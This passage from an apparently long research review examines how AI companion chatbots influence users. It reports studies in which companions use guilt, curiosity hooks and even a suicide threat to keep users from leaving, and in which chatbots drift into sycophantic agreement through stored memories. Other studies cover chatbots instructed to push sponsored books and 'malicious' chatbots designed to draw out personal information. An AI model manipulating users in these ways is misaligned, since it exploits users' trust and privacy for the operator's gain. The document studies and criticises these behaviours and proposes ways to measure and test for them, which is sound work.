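More recent work supports the finding but suggests a smaller effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a one-paragraph profile matching the person asking raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when a long stretch of other text separated it from the question.

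Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether the memory software was the cause. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a question that someone holding that belief would get wrong. Some models received the whole conversation, while others received only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

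| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Suppose a user says it is fine to read her sister's private messages, and the chatbot gives her good reasons why it isn't. A system that stores facts about the user may keep her opinion but not the chatbot's objection. A week later, the model has only a note of her opinion and may treat it as a preference to respect. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had originally supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

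The conversations were artificial, and the later question always concerned the user's mistake, which would happen much less often in ordinary use. When the stored belief was right, the memory systems also led models to correct their answers to 72–87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. But the model leans towards the stored belief whether or not it is true.

These tests measured what models wrote, not how it affected people. An interview in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) suggests one possible effect. A woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She said she came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. If this is common, a chatbot's agreement on one question could give it more influence later on another.

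### Spending money and sharing data

A chatbot can strongly affect what people choose to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot that placed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, but the difference was not reliable. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to pick sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%.

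A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, and the drop could have been due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but people were worse at noticing that intent. Readers could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them was about 5 percentage points lower.

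The readers had one session with a shopping assistant and no relationship with it, so the study shows how much a chatbot can sell without closeness. Moon's second experiment suggests that intimacy can also affect purchases, and the professor's cookies suggest the same of being remembered, but the first used simpler computers and the second involved a human relationship. No comparable estimate exists yet for recommendations from a companion the user loves.

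Chen and Hiniker's interviews describe two ways a relationship might lead to spending. One man paid for a companion whose invented life included autism and a family that did not accept it, much like his own. He thought the $40 was worth it because they could relate to each other. A woman said her companion sometimes picked arguments and blocked her. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

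The evidence is better for data sharing. The experiments by Moon, by Lee and by Park and colleagues found that people disclose more to a computer or chatbot when it discloses something first. Memory's effect on disclosure is less certain, and none of these studies shows that closeness caused people to disclose more.

### Staying when it is time to go

Users often say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, which gives the companion a chance to object. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations with six companion apps and ended each one by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there, while none did in the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. The rates for the five were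 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

The researchers next tested the appeals on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or used one of five appeals, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

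| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

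Every appeal kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The most effective was a simple appeal to curiosity, which did not make readers more eager to quit. The companion's claim that it existed only for the user, a simulated disclosure, added the least time and made many readers want to leave for good. Many participants stayed out of politeness, and they did not report staying because they enjoyed it. Three quarters of those whose continued chats the researchers examined repeated that they were leaving.

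A further experiment tested whether the curiosity hook works better once people know the companion, and found that it worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. Neither is long enough to form much of a bond, though, and appeals to guilt may need one. The participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and even the most effective appeal kept them in the chat for little more than another minute. These experiments show that a companion can delay the end of a chat, but they don't show that it can keep someone using it for a year.

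### Staying for months

Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats through a diary exercise. From this material, they defined "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which are interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own.

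The accounts include both simulated disclosure and simulated memory. One companion asked a woman every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another told a student that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left. One user's companion sometimes mentioned a small detail from days or weeks before, which made her feel that he had "genuinely remembered" what she told him.

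Some of these people stayed or came back for reasons they could describe, such as a companion that seemed alive, but others left anyway. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat. Another woman had second thoughts about deleting the app when her companion said goodbye, but the relationship still lasted no more than three months. When she logged in years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

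The study can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships and all of them chose which chats to share. It also can't show that a company intended any of it. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on a fictional man with a mental illness. A language model playing a jealous or desperate lover will produce lines to match without being instructed to protect revenue, although the company still decides whether to allow them.

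#### How memories raise the cost of leaving

Memory can keep a user in a relationship even if it doesn't make her feel any closer. A companion with two years of notes knows her father's history, her colleagues' names and which jokes she likes. A rival knows none of this. Economists call the cost of replacing something in this way a switching cost, and her decision can be written as:

gain from switching = value of the rival − value of the present companion − cost of starting again

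Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival would suit her better by 10 points. In the first week, having to tell it everything again would subtract 1 point, so she would gain 9 by switching. After two years, starting again might subtract 15, so she would lose 5. She therefore stays with the worse companion, although she likes it no more than she did at the start.

If she switched companions, she would have to tell the new one about her life again. She would also lose things she can't recreate by retelling them, such as the night the old companion talked her through her father's operation. A summary could tell a new companion about that night, but the new companion would not be the one she had talked to. Each time she confides something, she has more to retell or lose, so a chatbot that draws out more disclosure makes itself harder to replace.

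This would explain why memory did so little in the trials by Kirk and by Akbulut and their colleagues, while Chiu and Foote's interviewees feared losing their data. Both trials measured how people felt about the chatbot they had, without offering them another. A direct test would give people AI companions with different amounts of stored history, offer everyone a better companion, and count how many in each group switched.

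#### When an update changes the companion

A company can also take a companion away by changing it. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic.

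The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The updates are the obvious cause, because the change came so soon after them. The size of the reaction is harder to judge, since people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than most users, and an angry user may post several times. The study also counted words rather than diagnosing anyone. As Boles describes them, both updates changed how the chatbot behaved rather than what it had stored. People can therefore grieve when a companion's manner changes, even if its notes about them are intact. This fits the finding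 that warmth affected attachment more than memory did.

### Companionship, disclosure and well-being

Continued use could be good for users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Overall, more intensive use went with higher well-being, but the 11.8% who said they used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the rest (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25).

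The gap was wider among people who were more willing to confide in chatbots. In the model that includes disclosure, it follows this line, with disclosure measured in standard deviations from the average:

companionship gap in well-being = −0.28 − 0.38 × disclosure

The well-being gap is −0.28 at average disclosure and −0.66 at one standard deviation above average, and it disappears at one standard deviation below. Between people, by contrast, confiding usually goes with greater well-being. The link with disclosure is less certain than the overall gap. When the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship, the link was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

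The survey can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy, because it measured everything at one point in time and didn't assign participants to different conditions. Someone who is already miserable has more reason to look for a companion and more painful things to tell it. The chats that users donated are consistent with this. Among high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. A bereavement or an illness could also cause both the unhappiness and the confiding. The measure of well-being also included questions about loneliness and social support, so people who turn to chatbots because they lack friends would score badly from the start.

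Studies that follow people over time help, but they have not settled the question. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries that found evidence that lonely people sought companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which an AI relationship took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups.

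De Freitas and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. These students had chosen to use Replika, and the survey doesn't show what would have happened without it. But feeling supported is still a benefit to a lonely person, even if a friend would have been better.

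Dolan's article is mainly about a 2026 review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of chatbots and robots. The review found that none of the studies established true attachment or a distinct addiction. In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when separated. Fondness or frequent use alone is not enough. Addiction requires signs such as a loss of control or continued use despite serious harm.

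The review is a useful warning against calling every devoted user an addict. It covered few studies and was not presented as exhaustive, so it does not settle whether some users are truly attached or addicted. The grief after the updates resembles distress at separation, which is only one of the four parts of attachment. However, influence does not depend on a diagnosis. A user can stay because she is polite, curious or unwilling to start again.

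### The commercial motive

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when users stay longer. At the time of De Freitas and colleagues' audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and every audited app except Flourish sold premium features. Flourish, a public benefit corporation (a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit), was also the only app that never used an emotional appeal.

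This fits the idea that revenue encourages such appeals, but the other apps fit it less clearly. Chai carried advertising, yet it used the appeals far less often than PolyBuzz and Talkie, and less than half as often as Replika, which had no advertising. Differences between the models and their characters may matter as much as the source of income.

Advertising gives companies another reason to remember what users say. A note about a father's heart operation could help an advertiser sell health insurance or a funeral plan, and a chatbot could recommend either during a sympathetic conversation. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, despite having described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise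 the content and advertisements they see on its other products. Confiding in Meta's assistant may therefore change the advertisements a user sees, even if the assistant never tries to sell her anything.

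## How to measure elicited disclosure

To measure how much a chatbot's confiding leads users to disclose, researchers can randomly assign many people to a chatbot that confides or to an otherwise identical one that doesn't, and compare what the two groups reveal. Counting what users tell a confiding chatbot isn't enough, because they would have said some of it anyway. Suppose a user mentions her father's operation just after the chatbot has confided that it hates waiting for news. The chatbot's remark may have prompted hers, or she may have been about to explain why she would be slow to reply. Nobody can rerun her conversation without the chatbot's remark to see which is true.

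### The difference between two groups

Elicited disclosure is the personal information a user reveals because of how the chatbot behaves, beyond what the same user would otherwise have revealed. For a single feature, such as memory or simulated disclosure, researchers can estimate its average size as:

elicited disclosure = mean disclosure with the feature − mean disclosure without it

Random assignment makes the two groups about equally talkative, lonely and cautious on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the feature. Subtracting the control group's disclosure matters because people confide even in software that does little to encourage them. Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, studied conversations with a prototype daily planner that had minimal social ability and disclosed nothing in return. People still told it about themselves fairly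 often and kept doing so over several sessions.

The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group uses. A study can isolate the effect of a chatbot's confidences by comparing it with the same chatbot without them. If the comparison group uses a web form instead, the result also includes the effects of every other difference between a chat and a form, including the chatbot's questions, its warmth and people's tendency to continue a conversation they have started.

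Researchers should include everyone they assigned to a study condition in the analysis, even people who quit early. If a pushy chatbot drives away its most private users and the analysis leaves them out, the chatbot will seem better at getting people to disclose than it is.

### What the task needs

It makes sense to count information the task needs separately from anything else a user discloses. A user who wants help with a household budget has to reveal her income and rent, but not that she and her father no longer speak. A chatbot that gets her to state her rent more precisely may just be doing its job well.

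Privacy researchers use a theory called contextual integrity to judge whether a flow of information is appropriate to its setting. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that can be fine to share with a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary when renting a flat. *AirGapAgent* (2024), a paper on software that handles people's data for them, builds this idea into its definitions, so the same information can be private in one context and not in another. A fixed list of sensitive facts therefore can't determine what information a conversation needed.

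A chatbot can also widen the task. If it asks about the user's father and she then wants advice on how to talk to him, their quarrel becomes relevant to the conversation. Researchers who counted the quarrel as necessary information would exclude what the chatbot had drawn out. They can avoid this by judging necessity against the user's original request, using rules they wrote before reading any conversations. This works less well for companion chatbots, because a user who came for company has no task to judge necessity against. For those chatbots, researchers can report everything users disclose without dividing it into necessary and unnecessary details.

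### A worked example

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to plan a household budget with one of two chatbots, which differ only in that one confides in the user. The figures are invented. The middle columns give the average number of personal details per person.

| Kind of detail | Weight | Confiding chatbot | Plain chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and bills (needed) | Not counted | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
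| Hobbies, tastes and home town | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Family relationships | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Health, the user's or a relative's | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Counting everything, people gave the confiding chatbot 8.6 details and the plain one 6.2, a difference of 2.4. Leaving out what the budget needed reduces the difference to 2.2. The researchers then multiply each remaining detail by a weight for its sensitivity:

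confiding chatbot: (2.5 × 1) + (1.2 × 2) + (0.9 × 3) = 7.6

plain chatbot: (1.5 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 3) = 3.6

elicited disclosure = 7.6 − 3.6 = 4.0 points per person

Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed all 7.6 points to the confiding chatbot, nearly twice its estimated effect of 4.0. They should also report how uncertain that estimate is. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 in each group of 100, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, so the true effect would plausibly lie between 2.6 and 5.4.

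### Turning conversations into numbers

Before they can do this sum, researchers have to decide what counts as a detail and how deep each one is. Different methods can give very different results for the same text. In two invented examples, one user writes, "My dad has heart surgery on Thursday and I'm terrified, because we haven't spoken in two years," and another writes, "I like my coffee strong, I like my toast burnt and I eat my lunch after two."

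| Measure | Message about the father | Message about food |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 17 | 17 |
| "I", "my" and similar words | 2 | 6 |
| Separate personal details | 3 | 3 |
| Depth, from 0 to 3 | 3 | 1 |

#### Word counts

Word counts are easy to compute and can track changes from one message to the next. Programs such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) also sort words into categories, including pronouns and emotion words. The message about food shows the weakness of such counts, which Kleinert and colleagues also used.

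*Self-Disclosure Here and Now* (Kreiner and Levi-Belz, 2019), a review of these methods, describes an early study in which women described themselves in no more words than men did but disclosed more intimate information. A high word count can also reflect a wish to dominate the conversation.

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, found a similar mismatch with a robot. They had 50 people sort pipe fittings alongside an industrial robot arm that made small talk, disclosing either little about itself or a lot. Users said about the same number of words to both versions, but disclosed more to the one that disclosed less. A word count alone would have shown no effect. The result is also the opposite of what disclosure reciprocity predicts. However, each group had only 25 people, and the difference was larger among those who had worked with robots before.

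#### Human coding

Trained coders can distinguish serious disclosures from trivial ones. Joinson and Paine's *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet* describes a coding scheme based on Altman and Taylor's layers, with attitudes and opinions in the middle. Coders can measure breadth by counting topics and depth by assigning each disclosure to a layer.

To check that a scheme is usable, researchers have two people code the same material and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

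kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of messages and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Pineda and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.900 for levels of disclosure after their coders discussed disagreements and refined the labels.

Coders who read messages in isolation miss the context. Joinson and Paine give the example of someone who says "I'm the worlds worst cook", which might be a disclosure, a plea for help or a self-deprecating joke. Reading whole conversations helps, but it takes longer and exposes more of each participant's life to a stranger. Coders' own histories also affect what they judge to be intimate.

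#### Extraction by a language model

A language model can apply a coding scheme to thousands of conversations. The depth scores in the table above follow the scale Oh and colleagues gave their model: 0 for messages that reveal nothing about the speaker, 1 for surface facts, 2 for concrete difficulties, and 3 for vulnerable disclosures such as strong shame or a serious conflict. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) instead has a model judge facts, thoughts and feelings separately. A message scores 3 if at least two of them are deep, 2 if just one is, and 1 if it discloses only shallow things. The message about the father would score 3 under this scheme too, since it contains both a painful fact and a strong emotion.

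The number of disclosures these models count can depend on how people write. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to split sentences at words such as "and" or "because" when both halves could stand alone. "I was sad and I was angry" would therefore count as two disclosures, and "I was devastated" as one. A chatbot that got people to write longer sentences could raise the count without getting them to disclose much more.

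Checking the model against human coders helps only if the messages used resemble those in the study. Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with two coders on 65 messages. The model's counts differed from each coder's about as much as the coders' counts differed from each other, or slightly more. But the messages came from existing collections, including counselling conversations and Reddit confessions, rather than from the study's own chats about relationships, so the check can't show whether the model was equally accurate for people who used the chatbot with memory and those who used the one without it.

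#### Self-report scales

Questionnaires measure how much people say they have disclosed. The Self-Disclosure Index covers subjects such as their worst fears and closest relationships. *Is the Excessive Use of Microblogs an Internet Addiction?* describes the older Jourard Self-Disclosure Questionnaire, which has 60 items. For each item, people report whether they have told a particular person nothing (0), something in general terms (1) or the full details (2). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the survey of Character.AI users, used seven questions about how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts with chatbots, and separately classified each message in their chats as high, low or no disclosure.

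Self-report scales can measure what a disclosure meant to the person who made it, which a coder can only guess. But they can't show which facts the chatbot now has. Many also measure general habits or willingness to disclose, so they don't show what a particular chatbot did in a particular conversation.

### Why self-reports and counts disagree

Kreiner and Levi-Belz report that self-rated disclosure was not closely related to actual disclosure in the few studies that compared them. In their own study of recorded interviews, the speakers' words and fluency predicted how much independent judges thought they had disclosed, but the speakers' self-reports did not. This is partly because the questionnaires asked about a lasting tendency, and a person who is usually reserved can still be very open in one conversation.

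Disclosure counts and self-reports may measure different aspects of the same conversation. Someone who mentions ten small facts about her week has disclosed more items than someone who admits to an affair, but would probably rate the conversation as less intimate. This could explain why counts rose faster with memory in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, but self-reports did not.

People may also judge their openness partly by who was listening. *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots* reports that people believed they disclosed more to humans than to robots or conversational agents, but initial results showed no difference in what they actually said. Perhaps the same remark feels more revealing when the listener could judge or repeat it. A user might then underestimate how much she has told a chatbot because telling it felt safe.

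Self-reported disclosure and speaking time sometimes agree. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that caregivers who talked to the robot Pepper felt they disclosed more as the sessions went on, and spoke for about 2.8 seconds longer each time. However, both averages can rise even if the people who felt they disclosed most were not the ones who spoke longest.

Counting what users disclose is a better main measure of elicited disclosure than asking them to rate it, because what a company can store or sell depends on what users said rather than how they felt saying it. Ratings are still useful for showing whether users noticed.

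### A trial with 502 people

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that fits the definition closely. Each of 502 people had one conversation, on any topic they liked, with one of 12 chatbots, made by setting up each of three open-weight language models in four ways. One version of each model was an ordinary chatbot. The other three sought personal information by asking for it directly, by offering something useful before asking, or by adding empathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences, which the researchers call the reciprocal strategy.

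The outcome was the number of pieces of personal information in each dialogue. A language model specialised in extracting information searched for 103 categories, from names and hobbies to health conditions and credit card numbers. One of the researchers also coded 60 dialogues by hand, and the results agreed well with the model's (kappa 0.818). Kappa was only 0.32 for Microsoft's Presidio, which predates large language models.

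People disclosed the most information to the direct and benefit-based chatbots, with no reliable difference between the two. They disclosed less to the reciprocal chatbot, but significantly more than to the ordinary one, to which most people disclosed almost nothing. People saw the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the direct and benefit-based ones, and were less likely to report giving it false information. They trusted it about as much as they trusted the ordinary chatbot.

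Reciprocity came third out of four in the number of items collected. Zhan and colleagues call it the clear winner, which is true only in the sense that it gathered a good deal of information without making people suspicious. For a company that wants users to come back, that may matter more than a longer list of facts.

The choice of control group also matters in the trial, because the reciprocal style's elicited disclosure is positive when measured against the ordinary chatbot but negative against the direct chatbot. Asking questions probably accounts for much of the gap from the ordinary chatbot, which rarely asked for personal data in 84.9% of its dialogues, while the other three strategies asked at similar rates. The comparison with the direct chatbot therefore isolates the reciprocal style better. It suggests that people answered more selectively when the questions came with sympathy,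 or that the sympathy took up part of the conversation.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of simulated disclosure, because the reciprocal chatbot's stories were mostly about other people and came with emotional support and promises of confidentiality. A few participants found the stories inauthentic or unnecessary, but none complained about the support. This fits the earlier evidence that feeling understood matters more to users than hearing about the chatbot.

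Zhan and colleagues argue that the extractor didn't have to be perfect because they were comparing groups. This is right if it missed the same share of information in every group. If it was worse at picking facts out of long personal stories, it would have undercounted disclosures to the chatbots that drew out such stories. The hand-coded sample contained 15 dialogues for each strategy, which is too few to rule this out. The researchers also excluded 30 people who barely interacted with their chatbot, but the final groups were similar in size (40 to 45 people), so uneven exclusions probably had little effect.

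The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, drew out more disclosure than either smaller model. People were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, partly because it tended to ask several questions at once, but they did not see it as riskier or trust it less.

### Chatbots compared with forms

Companies already collect personal information with forms, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a form. They told 50 new participants that they could give details about themselves, such as age, religion and income, to get a more personalised chat. Twelve (24%) gave any details. With the three data-seeking strategies, more than 90% of people disclosed something.

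People also told the chatbots more interesting things than they wrote on the form. The open question at the end of the form drew answers such as "I like country music". Someone who asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up saying that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage.

The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it isn't an estimate of elicited disclosure. The researchers recruited the form group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the form or a chatbot. People also saw the form only once, before any conversation, and could click a button to continue without answering, whereas the chatbots could keep asking. One of the paper's comparisons also uses different measures for the two. It compares the share of people who completed every field on the form (6%) with the average share of questions that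 people answered for a chatbot (84% and 88% in the two groups examined). Someone who filled in 13 of the form's 14 specific fields would not count towards the 6%, but would score about 93% on the chatbot measure.

Joinson and Paine cite a 1999 finding that almost 95% of internet users had declined to give a website personal information and over 40% had given false demographic details.

An older study of questionnaires supports the idea that conversation gets fuller answers. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) collected opinions of two game trailers from about 600 gamers, half through an ordinary online survey and half through a chatbot. Across more than 5,200 written answers, those given to the chatbot were more informative, specific and relevant. Unlike the survey, the chatbot could follow up on short answers. But better answers about a game trailer don't necessarily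 reveal more about the person giving them, and because the study tested the chatbot as a whole, it can't show which features helped.

### False answers

The Jourard questionnaire has a separate code for having lied about a subject, which is scored as zero. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how well somebody now knows the speaker. By the same logic, false details should not count towards elicited disclosure.

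Correcting for false details can change which chatbot is found to elicit more disclosure. In an invented example, a direct chatbot elicits 10 details, of which 40% are false, and a reciprocal one elicits 7, of which 5% are false. The direct chatbot has then elicited 6 true details and the reciprocal one about 6.7.

Zhan and colleagues could check some answers against details, such as age and country, already held by Prolific, the platform that supplied their participants. They sampled 70 people who said they had given false information and 70 who said they had not. Among those they could check, 40 of the 41 who admitted lying had lied, and 17 of the 20 who said they had been truthful had told the truth. Of the 40 people confirmed to have lied, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a benefit-based one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to an ordinary one.

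This is good evidence that people were fairly honest about having lied. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a study of interview methods, similarly describes self-reported honesty as noisy but often related to behaviour. The split between strategies is less certain, because there was nothing to check for people who told the ordinary chatbot nothing about themselves, and Prolific's records can't confirm a story about a divorce.

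A technique that Joinson and Paine describe could help with the stories. Everyone secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they lied to the chatbot. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they say yes regardless. The researchers can't tell what any individual did, but they can work out the share of liars:

share who lied = 2 × share who said yes − 1

If 60% say yes, about 20% lied. The coin adds noise, so the study needs more participants, but nobody has to confess.

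Some answers are too vague to code simply as true or false. In Zhan and colleagues' study, one participant would say only that he was a man from Europe, and another gave an age range. These answers still narrow down who someone is, so coders could give them part of the weight of a full answer.

### Repeated details and longer conversations

If a user mentions her father's operation five times, a program that counts mentions will record five disclosures. Joinson and Paine define self-disclosure as telling something previously unknown so that it becomes shared knowledge. By this definition, only the first mention and any new details in later ones count.

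Repetition is a particular problem in studies of chatbot memory. A user whose chatbot forgets everything overnight has to explain on Friday that her father is ill, although she already said so on Monday. If researchers count each day separately, she appears to disclose more than a user whose chatbot remembered, even if both revealed the same facts. Counting distinct facts across the whole study avoids this. Researchers also have to decide how to count replies to the chatbot's guesses. If it remarks that she must be frightened, her one-word reply of "yes" tells it something new.

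Longer conversations raise another question, because they give people more time to reveal things:

total details = number of messages × details per message

Suppose people send 40 messages containing 12 personal details to a chatbot with memory, and 20 messages containing 8 to one without. The chatbot with memory has elicited 4 more details, although its users revealed fewer per message (0.3 against 0.4). The total is the right measure of elicited disclosure, because keeping someone talking is one way to elicit more. The rate per message helps explain how the feature works. Studies that fix the length of each session, as Akbulut and colleagues' did, largely prevent the chatbot from prolonging the conversation and could underestimate how much disclosure a feature elicits in ordinary use.

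Researchers also have to count people, not messages, when they calculate uncertainty. Messages in one conversation influence each other, so 100 messages from one participant are not 100 independent observations. Zhan and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating a single total for each dialogue.

### How to weight sensitivity

In Zhan and colleagues' total, a hobby counts as much as a credit card number. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, so the result mostly reflects fairly ordinary information. Weighting the details can correct for this, but the weights have to be chosen by someone.

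Researchers could weight disclosures by depth, which measures intimacy rather than danger. A thief could do more with someone's bank account number than with her fear of dying alone, though the fear is far more intimate. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven students initially considered information sensitive if someone else could use it to cause harm, such as identity theft. Weighting by harm would suit a study of data theft, and weighting by depth would suit a study of emotional dependence.

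The weights given to different kinds of detail can decide which feature appears to elicit more disclosure. Suppose one feature draws out 3 extra details about hobbies, while another draws out 0.5 about hobbies and 0.6 about health. With equal weights, the first feature elicits more (3 against 1.1). If a health detail counts more than about 4.2 times as much as a hobby detail, the second elicits more. Researchers should therefore fix their weights in advance, publish the unweighted counts too, and show whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

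Adding up weights also misses what details reveal in combination. Zhan and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions when they finished a doctorate, were promoted, launched a popular course and moved to a company. None of these details is very sensitive alone, but together they might identify the person.

### Regret

A high count of disclosures doesn't show that anyone was harmed, since a user may be glad she told a chatbot about her father. Measuring regret can help separate welcome disclosures from unwelcome ones. Akbulut and colleagues found no difference in regret after five days. But people may not regret a disclosure until they see an advertisement based on it or learn who can read it, so researchers should ask again weeks later.

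Asking about the conversation in general may also miss regret about particular remarks. A better test would show each participant a list of what the chatbot had learned and let her delete anything she wished it didn't know. The share she deleted could then serve as a second outcome alongside the count:

regretted disclosure = mean details deleted with the feature − mean details deleted without it

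This would also catch details that people had forgotten mentioning.

### Protecting the participants

To study elicited disclosure, researchers have to get people to reveal more than they otherwise would, which is the harm they are investigating. They also can't easily warn participants, because people who know their discretion is being tested will be more discreet. Zhan and colleagues told participants only that they would chat with an AI and give feedback, then explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data without penalty. They also ran all the models on their university's own computers, so no outside company received the conversations.

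Debriefing comes after the disclosure, though, and participants may also reveal other people's secrets. A woman who describes her father's illness may have agreed to take part in the study, but her father has not. Researchers can reduce the risk by extracting the counts they need and then deleting the text.

Other scientists would like to see that text to check the coding. Zhan and colleagues had permission to share anonymised dialogues but chose not to, because removing names and addresses would have left the life stories in place. A later case supports their caution. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of AI-conducted interviews with 1,250 professionals, who had consented to the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) found that one could often work out which publication a scientist in the collection was describing, and so narrow down or even establish who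 the scientist was. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which also examined real interviews, withheld its suspected matches because a wrong one could implicate an unrelated person.

Publishing the coding instructions, each participant's totals and some invented example dialogues would let others check much of the work without exposing anyone. Researchers can avoid collecting confidences by having another model play the user, but its answers can't establish how much a real person would reveal.

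## How to test a model for these behaviours

Developers can have a model play the user to see how their chatbot invites disclosure before real people confide in it. They can test for claims of human experience, personal questions that the conversation doesn't call for, invented shared history, and real memories raised at the wrong moment. Testers write the chatbot's stored notes, so they can check its claimed memories more easily than users can. If it says "I remember the night you told me about his first heart attack", they can check whether any note mentions a heart attack.

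### Claims of human experience

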